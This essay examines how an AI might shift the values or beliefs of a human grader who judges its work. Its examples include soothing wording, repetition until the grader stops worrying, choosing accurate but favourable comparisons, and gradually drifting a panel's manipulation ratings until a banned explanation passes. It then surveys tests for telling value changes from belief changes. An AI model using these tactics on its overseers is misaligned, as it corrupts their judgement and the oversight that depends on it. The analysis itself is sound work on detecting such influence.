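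However, persuasion isn't justified just because everything said is true. The European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that accurate information can mislead people if the way it is presented distorts their decision. The Commission also says that making an informed decision involves understanding, among other things, how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. An AI that chose unemotional wording to make graders care less, without telling them, would be harder to defend than one that openly argued for caring less.

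Being open isn't always a defence either. Suppose the AI announces that it will repeat the same accurate message in every report until the grader stops worrying, and after some months the grader does. The prohibition also covers techniques people know about but cannot control or resist, so it could apply to the repetition if the harm were serious enough. Under the Google DeepMind definition, the answer would depend on whether dulling someone's concern counts as weakening their reasoning.

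*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Honest, open argument about a value is therefore not manipulation. But Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's autonomy by offering balanced perspectives where relevant and being wary of promoting its own views. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. An AI that gave a grader only the case for worrying less would fit poorly with this aim, even if everything it said was true.

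Anthropic comes closest to addressing values directly when it says it wants AIs to help people "reflect in ways they would endorse, including about ethics". Its rule of thumb is that it is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset to find out. This would flag an AI that secretly soothed a grader, but not the open argument. The rule also doesn't specify when the person finds out, and a grader who would be angry to learn of the soothing while they still cared about the harm might not mind once they had stopped caring. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be ethically complicated.

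Another test, from the philosopher Ben Colburn, applies directly to preferences. As Franklin and colleagues summarise it, subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't correctly understand. A reviewer can apply this test by asking the grader why they now give the value less weight. If the grader cites an argument that the AI did make, the account is at least partly right. The account is probably wrong if the grader credits years of experience but the change followed a switch to blander reports. People are often poor at explaining their own attitudes, so a wrong answer would be a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation.

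All these definitions permit the AI's open argument, and a defender of process legitimacy can accept that result. If the grader understood the argument, had time to reject it and was convinced, the new weight is the grader's own, even though it favors the AI. The remaining problem is that the grader heard only from a party with an interest in the verdict. Courts handle this by letting lawyers argue openly for their clients and making sure both sides speak. A company could similarly require someone else to present the case for keeping a weight whenever an AI argues for changing it.

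### Consent, degrees and the wish to turn back

Ammann's test relies on people being able to change course, but people sometimes freely choose a process that removes this ability. Some changes may even require giving it up, just as a hanging bridge can be safe to cross only if you don't stop in the middle. If a person agrees to such a change now, and would still endorse it with fuller knowledge and more reflection, it seems odd to call the change unacceptable just because they couldn't have stopped halfway.

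Ammann sees the appeal of this objection and accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good changes. It would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button started a process that people could back out of. Ammann still thinks legitimacy is worth insisting on, because abandoning it risks much worse outcomes. Ammann also doubts that each person has a single ideal self to consult, or that anyone could know in practice what it would accept.

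A less strict reply would let people give up the ability to refuse for a limited time, if they know what will happen and can reconsider at the end. Alice asked her diet assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, but she could still regret the plan and cancel it the next day if the assistant allowed that. Elsa agreed to attend some meetings, but not to the drugs or to losing her ability to leave. A grader might reasonably agree to keep a new weight for a month as an experiment. Agreeing to let an AI reduce the weight until the grader no longer wanted to object would be more like Elsa's case.

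It is also hard to say how much self-determination is enough. Parents, schools and employers influence people's values long before an AI does, often for their own purposes. Ammann agrees that nobody fully escapes their surroundings, and thinks the best people can do is look for processes that sometimes take them beyond their original outlook. The claim that some changes are legitimate and others aren't doesn't require a sharp boundary, since Daniel's case can differ from Elsa's even if Finley's falls between them. Steven Byrnes, by contrast, doubts that there is a principled line to find. Even if Ammann is right, a company deciding whether to accept a grader's verdict needs a threshold, and the jazz cases don't provide one.

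Kanwal and Tran propose limits that a designer could put into numbers. One of them, bounded influence, caps the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and their expected preferences under a reference policy, both at each moment and in total over time. In the earlier example of slow drift, where the weight falls by 10% at each review, the distances from 40 are 4, 7.6 and 10.8, assuming that the grader would have stayed at 40 without the AI. If the cap at each moment is 5, the AI exceeds it at the second review, although no single review lowered the weight by more than 4. Kanwal and Tran describe this cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures distance from the reference, so the cap also limits gradual changes like this one.

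Such a limit treats all changes of the same size alike. It would stop a grader from raising the weight on data leaks from 10 to 40 after an afternoon reading victims' accounts, but would allow an AI to lower the weight by 4 through trickery. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other requirements, including that the AI shouldn't be expected to increase people's factual errors and should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. They also let the reference vary, so a designer could compare an educational AI with a human tutor. They accept that staying close to how a person's values would develop without the AI may be the wrong aim when those values come from addiction or discrimination.

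The hardest case for Ammann's test is a person who could turn back but no longer wants to. Once Elsa loves jazz and the cult, she would stay even if the leaders let her leave. Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement requirement doesn't help, because it judges the whole process by the person's final preferences. A conversion thorough enough to remove all regret would satisfy it, although their limit on influence might still rule the conversion out.

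Ammann's account supports the reply that the test is whether Elsa could have stopped while the change was under way and her old values still gave her a reason to. Her contentment afterwards doesn't show that she could have, just as Daniel's doesn't count against him. A reviewer would need evidence from the time of the change, such as whether the person knew what was happening, had chances to pause and ever used them.

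When change is gradual, those chances become less useful as it proceeds. A grader whose weight has dropped from 40 to 36 may still be alarmed at the thought of reaching 20, but at 25 may see nothing wrong with it. A pause is therefore most useful early, and the grader could arrange one in advance by asking a colleague to step in if the weight falls below 35. The grader would then work without the AI for a while, hear the case for the old weight and decide again. The earlier values determine only when this second look happens, and the grader remains free to settle on 20.

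## The view that no principled line exists

Judging the process assumes that a designer could identify and write down a difference between good and bad ways of changing someone's values. Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain's algorithms at Astera, doubts this. His essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (11 May 2026), which also criticises Harms's stopgap, ends with the guess that manipulation has no "True Name". A "True Name" is a definition robust enough that a powerful AI could be built around it without finding a way to satisfy the words and defeat their purpose.

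Byrnes wants such a definition for his work on hypothetical AI systems that would learn and plan much as human brains do. If one of these systems cared only about people feeling good, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He hoped that an aversion to manipulating people could help restrain it.

### Tracing a choice to its source

Byrnes starts with how people ordinarily explain behaviour. Someone reaching for a coffee mug moves in ways that are hard to predict in detail, but reliably ends up drinking the coffee. We say the person wants coffee, and we treat this want as having no further cause. In this everyday picture, free will is an uncaused source of action.

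On this view, whether someone was manipulated depends on whose will their action traces back to. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as his instrument. We assign blame similarly. Someone who brainwashes another person into wanting to rob a bank is at least partly responsible for the robbery, even though the robber wanted to do it.

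People also choose what to call an interaction by whether they like it. The same conversation can be called "manipulation" or "counsel", much as the same woman can be called an "old maid" or an "elderly spinster" in Stevenson's example. Byrnes points out that there are books called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but not *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*. He thinks the two habits support each other, because people tend to count a motive they welcome as part of their own will and one they dislike as an intrusion. A grader who comes to worry less about a harm might say "I changed my mind" if they are glad of the change, or "it wore me down" if they resent it.

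### When every desire has a cause

Contrary to this picture, desires have causes. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, for example, and Byrnes says he can see himself as somewhat "puppeteered" by it. The more confidently he can predict a desire from its cause, the less it seems to come from his free will.

An AI with a good enough model of the grader could find causes behind the original weight of 40, such as a bad incident years ago or a cautious first manager. It could also predict how an honest or a soothing explanation would affect that weight. Byrnes expects such an AI to see people much as an engineer sees a pile of rocks to balance. The engineer can predict how the pile will respond to a push, and asking whether the push respects the pile's free will makes no sense.

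Byrnes takes seriously the objection that people use this muddled concept every day and still manage to help each other, but he fears that an AI would plan its conversations with an accurate model of people. Its concept of manipulation, which belongs to an inaccurate model, would then no longer constrain it. He compares this to the way the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night. He could work at NASA without losing that illusion, but he would plan lunar trajectories with physics.

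None of this shows that manipulation is unreal. Byrnes himself draws a comparison with people's everyday physics, which is also wrong in places, though many of its concepts correspond roughly to things physicists can define. In a comment under the essay, he says he is sure socks exist although he can't define one mathematically, and that he only wants readers to see that manipulation might not be like socks. His case therefore depends on whether anyone can find a better definition, and he goes through several candidates.

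One proposal counts influence as counsel if it moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and as manipulation if it moves them away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doubts that such reflection has a single result, or that everyone would like the result. He also finds this goal, like Harms's stopgap, too abstract to give to a brain-like AI.

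Another candidate is the researcher Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", which defines an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. This doesn't rule out brainwashing, because a person who carries out a clever plan to get paperclips is still an agent in this sense, even if an AI brainwashed them into wanting paperclips. Penalising the AI for large effects on the world doesn't separate brainwashing from good advice either, because good advice can also have large effects.

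### The explainer's dilemma

Byrnes has more sympathy for an AI that doesn't care what its listener ends up wanting. It would provide relevant information that might change the listener's desires, but it would not choose the information to change them in a particular direction. This is close to removing the AI's incentive to change values.

He rejects it because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be discovering unfamiliar truths and explaining them to people. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and keeps trying new explanations until one works. Byrnes doubts that a brain-like AI could do this without caring whether the listener understands. But an AI that cares is trying to produce a particular state in the listener's mind, and a new understanding can bring new desires. The designer therefore seems to have to choose between an AI that explains badly and one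 that steers the people it teaches.

An obvious solution is to let the AI try to change only the grader's beliefs. In an invented example, a release has a fault the grader has never come across. After a crash, the software may show one customer's unsent drafts to another. The true probability of this is 0.20, and the AI gets credit only for bringing the grader's estimate close to that figure. It could compare the fault to a letter delivered to the wrong house, or to a stranger reading over someone's shoulder. With either comparison, the grader learns how the fault happens, how likely it is and what customers would see.

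| Comparison | Grader's estimate | Weight given to the new harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdelivered letter | 0.20 | 15 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| Stranger reading over a shoulder | 0.20 | 45 | 6 − 9 = −3 |

Both explanations are fully accurate, but the grader approves the release after one and rejects it after the other. Even an AI with no preference between the verdicts has to explain the fault, and its wording affects how much weight the grader gives the harm. The grader's earlier values may not settle how much weight is right, because the grader had never considered this harm. An AI that gains even slightly from approval can choose the explanation that leads to it and still be fully accurate.

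One commenter on the essay suggested that the AI should try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not try to influence their conclusion. If they understood an argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not press further. In the example, it could give both comparisons and explain where each is misleading. This resolves much of the dilemma, since a teacher can care whether a student follows an argument without caring whether the student accepts it. But someone still has to decide what full understanding includes. If it includes vividly imagining how customers would feel, the AI will probably raise the weight; otherwise the weight will probably stay low.

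Another commenter would let the AI influence beliefs only in permitted ways, usually on questions people have asked and without regard to what they do with the answers. For example, an AI helping people write the rules for its own behaviour could explain the relevant considerations and leave an open note saying that it expects a certain rule to work badly, but it shouldn't frame the discussion to get a different rule. The commenter accepts that this might make the AI less helpful. The loss may be tolerable for an evaluator reviewing one piece of work, because the AI can answer follow-up questions without aiming for a particular verdict.

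Byrnes would rather have the AI that cares. His favourite plan in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, posted in July 2026, is for an AI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which works out what is true and keeps pressing when people misunderstand. He expects the plan to fail, but likes the alternatives even less. A commenter on the May essay pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants to correct people, and can't tell that the theory is false. A sincere AI wouldn't knowingly mislead a grader, but it could still be wrong.

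### Falling back on people's judgment

Without a definition of manipulation, developers could train an AI to predict which interactions people would consider good or bad overall, and to avoid the bad ones. People can recognise rudeness without being able to define it, and the AI might learn to recognise manipulation in the same way. Byrnes describes this as giving up on a True Name and relying on human judgment. He expects people who work on language models to see it as the obvious solution.

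The judgment has to come before the interaction, since a brainwashed person would be happy about the brainwashing afterwards. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, from March 2026, Byrnes illustrates how this could work with Alex, who admires Hugh and would love his approval. Hugh values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would then be impressed. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. An AI that judged its plans by its supervisor's present views would have a similar reason not to manipulate the supervisor.

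A supervisor could not inspect the billions of plans that such an AI might consider, so the AI would need a learned stand-in for the supervisor. The stand-in might come to differ from the supervisor. It would also be limited by what the supervisor knows, so it might be unable to judge a plan that depends on physics the supervisor has never heard of.

Even an accurate stand-in has to be updated as people's views change, and the AI can influence those views. Suppose a panel rates explanations from 0 to 100 for how manipulative they seem, and the AI may use any that score below 50. At first, a mildly soothing explanation scores 45 and a strongly soothing one scores 60. After a year of reading mildly soothing explanations, the panel finds them normal and scores them at 30. The strongly soothing one now scores 48, so the AI may use it, having obeyed the rule throughout.

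Byrnes worried in May that an AI with a strong goal of its own could shift human norms like this until they permitted what it wanted, perhaps without intending to. By July he thought he had been wrong to treat the problem as unsolvable in principle. His later essay presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, who says that an AI that cares about respecting people could notice that its behaviour was gradually changing their norms, and object to that. Human culture drifts with little planning because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could look ahead. Byrnes still thinks the approach could fail in practice if the AI's other goals outweigh this concern.

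Byrnes also describes a dilemma about the AI's own values. If designers don't lock in some values, such as that torture is bad, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. If they do lock some in, they prevent moral growth and may build an AI that breaks when the world changes. He leans towards not locking values in, partly because human societies already live with that risk, and hopes that the AI would use foresight to preserve what matters. The same choice applies to the panel's standards. Freezing the first year's ratings would stop the drift, but would also preserve any mistakes in them.

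One commenter thinks ordinary supervision is enough. People could instruct an obedient AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases for them to decide. If the AI secretly liked pink ponies, it would have to admit that it kept describing futures with ponies in flattering terms, and the person could tell it to stop. Another commenter replies that a clever AI could steer the person away from asking, or arrange for someone else to ask. The first commenter answers that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for ways around it. That would let people manage without a definition of manipulation, but only if developers had already given the AI the right motive.

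A third comment describes, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that doesn't rely on the person the AI has influenced. The AI would consider the future self that would result from each action it might take, and would act only if those selves approved on the whole. A super-persuasive advertisement for paperclips would fail, because most of the future selves would not have seen it and would hate the result. Unlike the rule that gives every set of values a veto, this one lets a majority outvote a few strange selves. It leaves open how much each self should count. If one experience would make someone care more about cats, and half the weight goes to selves who have had it, the person ends up with half the change.

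### Caused choices that still answer to reasons

Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think a choice can have causes and still be free. On one version of this view, a choice's freedom depends on whether it responds to reasons. A comment on the essay takes a similar position. It describes the will as an appetite for whatever a person's reason presents as good. Education and experience shape this appetite, but the resulting actions still belong to the person. Counsel helps people reason more clearly about what is good, while manipulation misleads them or bypasses their reason. A parent can therefore persuade a child to choose education over drugs without manipulating the child, even though this changes what the child wants.

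Suppose two graders have each lowered the weight they give a harm from 40 to 20, one because the AI argued that the harm was easy to reverse, the other because the AI repeated a soothing message for months. Both then learn that the harm can't be reversed. The grader who was persuaded by the argument raises the weight again, and the other doesn't. An AI could have predicted both reactions, but the graders still differ in how they respond to new information. Similarly, a teacher can reliably predict that a pupil will add 7 and 5 correctly because the pupil knows how to add.

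This reply shows that "counsel and manipulation don't really differ" doesn't follow from "every desire has a cause". Byrnes accepts something close to this reply. Another commenter argued that control theory can give "wanting" a precise meaning, since in that theory a system controls for a result if it keeps pushing its error towards zero. Byrnes agreed that a well-defined concept can capture much of a confused everyday one, and thought it pointless to argue over whether the well-defined concept is what people really meant. He noted that even Daniel Dennett, who defended compatibilism in a 1984 book, suggested in a 2015 preface that it might be better to drop the term "free will".

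His worry about prediction still applies when an AI can choose which good reasons to mention. The better the AI can predict the grader, the more precisely it can choose the conclusion that the grader will reach by sound reasoning. A designer could prevent this only by restricting how the AI selects its reasons, which brings back the explainer's dilemma.

Another commenter proposed that persuasion is counsel if it benefits the listener, even if the speaker benefits too, and manipulation if it benefits only the speaker. The commenter measured benefit by evolutionary fitness, which few evaluators would accept as a guide to what they ought to care about. The test also suits evaluators poorly because a harmful software release mainly hurts users rather than the evaluator.

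A more promising reply uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about trusting one's future opinions. Someone who learned that tomorrow she would put the chance of rain at 70% should normally put it at 70% today. There are exceptions, such as when she expects to be drunk or deceived. The commenter calls a change of opinion legitimate if the person could trust its result in advance, and extends the idea to preferences. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the preference it would give them.

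A grader might similarly say, before reading victims' accounts of data leaks, "Whatever weight I end up with will be better than the one I have now." Few would say that before months of soothing repetition. This test relies on the grader's earlier judgment but, unlike a fixed baseline, doesn't protect the grader's earlier values. The commenter admits that it only defines "legitimate" and doesn't explain which processes deserve trust, and expects that explanation to be as complicated as human values. So the test provides a usable question for graders, but not the simple formula that Byrnes was looking for. An AI could also earn a grader's trust and then abuse it.

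### A blurred boundary with clear cases

As Ammann's jazz cases suggested, a distinction can be real without being sharp. One commenter similarly complained that discussion of the essay made the problem sound impossible, even though clear cases exist. In therapy or life coaching, for example, people can consent to influence that would otherwise be manipulation. Another commenter doubted that these cases are so clear, since a fair number of people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. People who consent in advance are predicting that the changes will be good, and they can be wrong.

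That objection weakens consent as a test, but other clear cases, such as the cult's use of drugs on Elsa, are enough to reject the claim that all influence on values is alike. They don't refute Byrnes's more limited claim, because a definition for a powerful AI has to work in the unclear cases too. He compares his worry to the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an AI barred from one way of reaching its goal moves to the closest one still allowed. An AI whose goal is approval, and which may not use clear manipulation, has reason to use whichever disputed form of influence is most effective.

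A company can respond by drawing its line well inside the safe region. If the panel agrees that explanations scoring below 30 are fine and those above 70 are manipulative, the AI could be limited to those below 30. It would lose some good explanations, perhaps including the most vivid. Similarly, no fact about roads makes 50 kilometres an hour safe and 51 dangerous, but a speed limit still prevents accidents. Unlike a speedometer, though, a panel can become less reliable as its members get used to soothing explanations. The company would need to have people who haven't worked with the AI rate the old explanations again from time to time, and compare their scores with the panel's.

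## Whether a change of values can be told from a change of beliefs

If fresh raters find an explanation more manipulative than the panel now does, the company knows that its panel has changed. It can't tell from the scores whether the members learned that the soothing claims are mostly true or stopped minding them. Most of the answers to the baseline problem, including Harms's penalty and path-specific objectives, depend on that distinction. The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues doesn't make it, because θ covers both beliefs and values.

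### One verdict, two explanations

In the grader's formula, 6 − w·p, only the product of the weight w and the probability p affects the verdict. A grader who starts with a weight of 40 and a correct probability estimate of 0.20 gets a product of 8 and a score of −2, and rejects the release. After talking to the AI, the grader scores the release at +2, so the product must have fallen to 4. The AI may have convinced the grader that the harm is half as likely (40 × 0.10) or led the grader to care half as much about it (20 × 0.20). It may also have changed both, for example to a weight of 25 and a probability of 0.16.

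More verdicts of the same kind don't help tell these cases apart. If the company asks how large the benefits must be for the grader to approve, the answer in each case is anything above 4.

Economists know this as the identification problem for state-dependent utility. A state is one way things might turn out, and utility is state-dependent if the value of a given outcome, such as receiving a sum of money, varies with the state. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out the general result. Let μ(s) be the probability that a person gives to state s, and u_s(x_s) the utility of what an option gives her in that state. She ranks options by

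Σ μ(s) · u_s(x_s)

Now replace μ with any other probabilities μ′ that are above zero in every state, and rescale each utility in the opposite direction:

u′_s = (μ(s) / μ′(s)) · u_s

The new probabilities cancel out, and every option keeps its old score. Even someone who knew every choice she would make between such options could not tell which pair of probabilities and values was hers.

In Tsakas's main example, Guillain-Barré syndrome has paralysed a man, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. His wife is indifferent to buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference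 means she gives him only a 10% chance.

The usual solution is to assume that a dollar is worth the same in every state. Leonard Savage, whose theory of probability relied on this, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he could live with it until someone found something better. A company could make the same assumption and ask the grader to bet on whether the harm will occur. The bets would reveal p if money were worth as much to the grader after an incident as after a month without one. But a grader who would lose a bonus after an incident would value the money more in that case, so the bets would overstate p.

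Some theorists have replied that the ambiguity is harmless because every version predicts the same choices. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers with the example of an investor who consults an expert about house prices. She wants to know what the expert believes, not whether he will buy a house. A company that reviews an AI is in the same position. It can already see that the grader approves, and wants to know what the AI did to get that approval.

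### Finding the belief indirectly

Tsakas's solution adds a proxy, a second uncertain event that the person has no separate reason to care about. Suppose the husband enters a trial of a promising drug, and a coin toss decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not the result. An experimenter asks her how likely it is that he got the drug, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he stays paralysed. Each question fixes the state of his health, so her feelings about it can't distort her answer.

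Say she answers 0.80 and 0.40. The overall probability that he got the drug is 0.50, so if r is her probability that he recovers during the trial,

0.80·r + 0.40·(1 − r) = 0.50

which gives r = 0.25. The probability that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Half of all cases are placebo cases, so her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. The placebo does nothing, so this is also what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. Once the experimenter knows it, her attitude to the insurance reveals the factor of 81.

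The method needs four conditions:

- once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had;
- one possible result, here the placebo, leaves her original belief about his recovery as it was;
- she accepts the announced odds of 50%;
- she thinks the drug makes a difference, since otherwise her two answers would be equal and r could be anything.

Choices can confirm only the last of these, and only if the first holds. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher also replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend.

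A company could toss a coin to decide whether a release gets a working safety patch or a dummy, then ask the grader how likely it is that the release got the working patch if harm occurs, and how likely if it doesn't. Asking before and after the AI's explanation would give p and w for each time. The first condition fails if the grader feels worse about harm that got past a real patch. Small errors in the answers also matter. If the wife had said 0.75 instead of 0.80, the calculation would put her belief at about 14% instead of 10%.

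Researchers who study long series of choices usually assume either what people want or what they believe in order to infer the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that do this, one in economics and one in machine learning. Sometimes researchers can treat people's goals as known. In one study, researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that the players wanted only to win the game. More often, researchers assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

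If the company assumes that the grader's weight is still 40, it will count every change as a change of belief. If it assumes that the grader knows the true probability, it will mistake a successful lie for a change of values. Models of how people choose routes through a city can go wrong in the second way. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a model that omits something relevant may represent a traveller's beliefs as preferences. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she expects traffic may appear to dislike bridges.

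Observing the person in several different environments can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover someone's rewards up to a constant, but the researcher must again know what the person expects in each. Inferring rewards is harder when a grader is still learning the job, because most methods assume that people already choose nearly as well as they can. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They prove that an observer can infer a learner's preferences under some conditions, and that no method can guarantee this under others.

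### Allowing for mistakes

In the cases so far, the grader has multiplied w by p correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone who may also reason badly. They split a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes her biases and false beliefs. Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof is trivial, because one can always suppose a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

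At least three absurd accounts therefore fit every verdict the grader will ever give. The grader might want nothing and act by reflex, might want to give exactly the verdicts they give, or might want the opposite and always choose the option they consider worst.

Preferring the simplest account doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these are among the simplest, because a short program can construct each of them from a description of the behaviour. They also argue, without claiming a proof, that any believable account is much more complicated. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a believable account also produces another account that fits equally well and is about as simple. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily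 remove the ambiguity.

An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions. A company can presumably assume that its graders dislike harm to users and can follow a simple formula. But a third possible explanation for a changed verdict is that the grader has kept the same weight and probability but started approving reports without applying either.

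After a manipulative advertisement, a shopper may have new wants and act on them sensibly, or still have her old wants and act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that either description can fit everything she does.

In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She stays in. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks he probably doesn't have those cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence to mean that he does have them. Her belief and her desire are both reversed in the second explanation, so her choice is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could find out which explanation is right by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand.

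### Stipulating the probability

The company can do something similar with the grader by telling it to assume that the probability of harm is 0.20 and then asking for a verdict.

| What the AI changed | w | p | Grader's own score | Score if p is stipulated as 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0.20 | −2, rejects | −2, rejects |
| Belief | 40 | 0.10 | +2, approves | −2, rejects |
| Value | 20 | 0.20 | +2, approves | +2, approves |

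The two graders who approved for different reasons now give different verdicts. The idea is old in decision theory. Tsakas mentions 1983 work by Karni and colleagues that used people's hypothetical choices under given probabilities, and considers such methods cumbersome because the choices are hypothetical.

The verdict at this single stipulated probability shows only whether the weight is above or below 30. If the AI had lowered the weight from 40 to 32, the grader would still reject the release, with a score of −0.4. The company can learn more by raising the stipulated probability in steps until the grader switches from approval to rejection. For a weight of w, the verdict changes at a probability of 6/w, which is 0.15 for a weight of 40, about 0.19 for 32 and 0.30 for 20.

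The test depends on the grader using the stipulated probability. A grader who reads it quickly may answer partly from their own estimate. Suppose the grader whose belief fell to 0.10 uses 0.15, halfway between that belief and the stipulated 0.20. The score is then zero, and the company infers a weight of 30, although the grader's weight is still 40. A grader who ignores the stipulated probability altogether approves the release, and the company can't distinguish them from one whose values have changed.

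A second question, in which the company stipulates that the harm is impossible, can detect this. Every grader who follows the instruction should then give a score of 6, whatever weight they put on the harm. The half-attentive grader still has an effective probability of 0.05 and gives a score of 4.

The grader must believe the number as well as pay attention to it. A grader who suspects exaggeration will adjust it downwards, which has the same effect as inattention. Another may suspect that the company is hinting at something worse and treat 0.20 as 0.30. If the AI has lowered this grader's weight to 20, the score is again zero. The company, assuming the grader used 0.20, infers a weight of 30 and underestimates the change. It could avoid this by asking about an invented release on which the grader has no opinion. But the grader may have come to care less only about the harm in this release,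 and the company would then miss the change by asking about an invented one.

Motivated reasoning poses a different problem, because what people want can affect what they believe. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested this in a laboratory. A computer picked Urn X or Urn Y. Participants saw the colour of one ball from that urn and reported how likely the urn was to be X. The urns stood in one of two carts with different mixtures of balls, and participants didn't know which cart the computer had used, so they could interpret the colour in two competing ways. In one block they earned the same whichever urn it was, while in the other they earned more if it was X, though the odds were unchanged.

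The extra money raised the reported probability of Urn X by 1.7 percentage points on average. Most participants weighed both carts, and their reports rose by only 0.5 points. But about 17% relied on whichever cart best fitted the ball, and their reports rose by 8.4 points. A grader who settles on the single most plausible story about a fault may also tend to choose a convenient one.

Suppose an AI makes the grader more eager for the release, so that the benefits count for 7 instead of 6, and wishful thinking then lowers the grader's estimate from 0.20 to 0.12. The grader approves at 7 − 4.8 = +2.2. With the probability stipulated as 0.20, the score is 7 − 8 = −1 and the grader rejects, so the company would conclude that the AI had changed only a belief. It could correct the estimate, but the grader would still be more eager than before and might soon find another reason for optimism. If the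 company raised the stipulated probability in steps, the grader would switch from approving to rejecting at 0.175 instead of 0.15. That difference would be easy to miss if the grader's answers were as unsteady as those in the kidney study.

Tsakas points out that the identification problem can also affect research on motivated reasoning. People with a stake in an outcome may value money differently depending on what happens, so bets that seem to show wishful thinking may partly reflect this difference in how they value money.

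### Weights that depend on facts

The grader's values may not have changed even if the test works perfectly and the company establishes that w fell from 40 to 20 while p stayed the same. Suppose the harm is that customers can see one another's unsent drafts. The grader gives it a weight of 40 because each hour of exposure counts for 10 and the grader expects four hours. The AI explains, truthfully, that a new safeguard ends the exposure after two hours. The weight halves, and the grader now approves the release at a stipulated probability of 0.20, although each hour of exposure still counts for 10.

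The grader cared about the incident only because of the exposure it would cause, so a rubric that fixed the weight of an incident at 40 would count the AI's honest explanation as a distortion. To avoid that, the company should fix the weight of an hour of exposure at 10 and stipulate the length of the exposure along with its probability. But an hour of exposure may matter only because of the embarrassment it causes, and embarrassment may matter only because of something else. The chain ends with whatever the grader cares about for its own sake, and few people could say exactly what that is.

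Attitudes to risk can also depend on facts, though people often treat them as a matter of temperament. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (Liu, 2026) models someone who revises her attitude to risk as she learns more about her situation, under a rule that keeps her earlier and later assessments consistent. Another party who controls only her information can then influence how cautious she becomes. In the model, her new attitude follows from her old one and what she has learned, though an onlooker might think her character had changed.

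### Attention, definitions and experience

Sometimes an AI changes a grader's verdict without giving the grader new information. In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List propose that people's preferences depend on which properties of their options are salient to them at the time. On this view, a person has a stable ranking of combinations of properties, but only some properties affect her preferences at any given moment. When another property becomes salient, her preferences can change even though the ranking stays the same.

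Suppose the grader knows that many of the customers are teenagers but hasn't thought about it. The AI mentions it, the weight rises from 20 to 45, and at a probability of 0.20 the score goes from +2 to −3. The grader has learned nothing new and might truthfully say, "I've always cared about that." This would count as a change of value under the stipulation test, but it shouldn't if being fully informed requires having the facts in mind as well as knowing them. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions include enough time to think, which suggests that a reminder can be part of informing someone.

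A company could show the grader a checklist of relevant features before and after the conversation. If the grader gives each feature the same weight both times, with the whole list in view, the AI probably redirected the grader's attention without changing the grader's underlying ranking. But whoever writes the checklist also decides what the grader will notice. And an AI can reassure a grader just by filling its report with details about faster loading times and mentioning the harm once, accurately, near the end.

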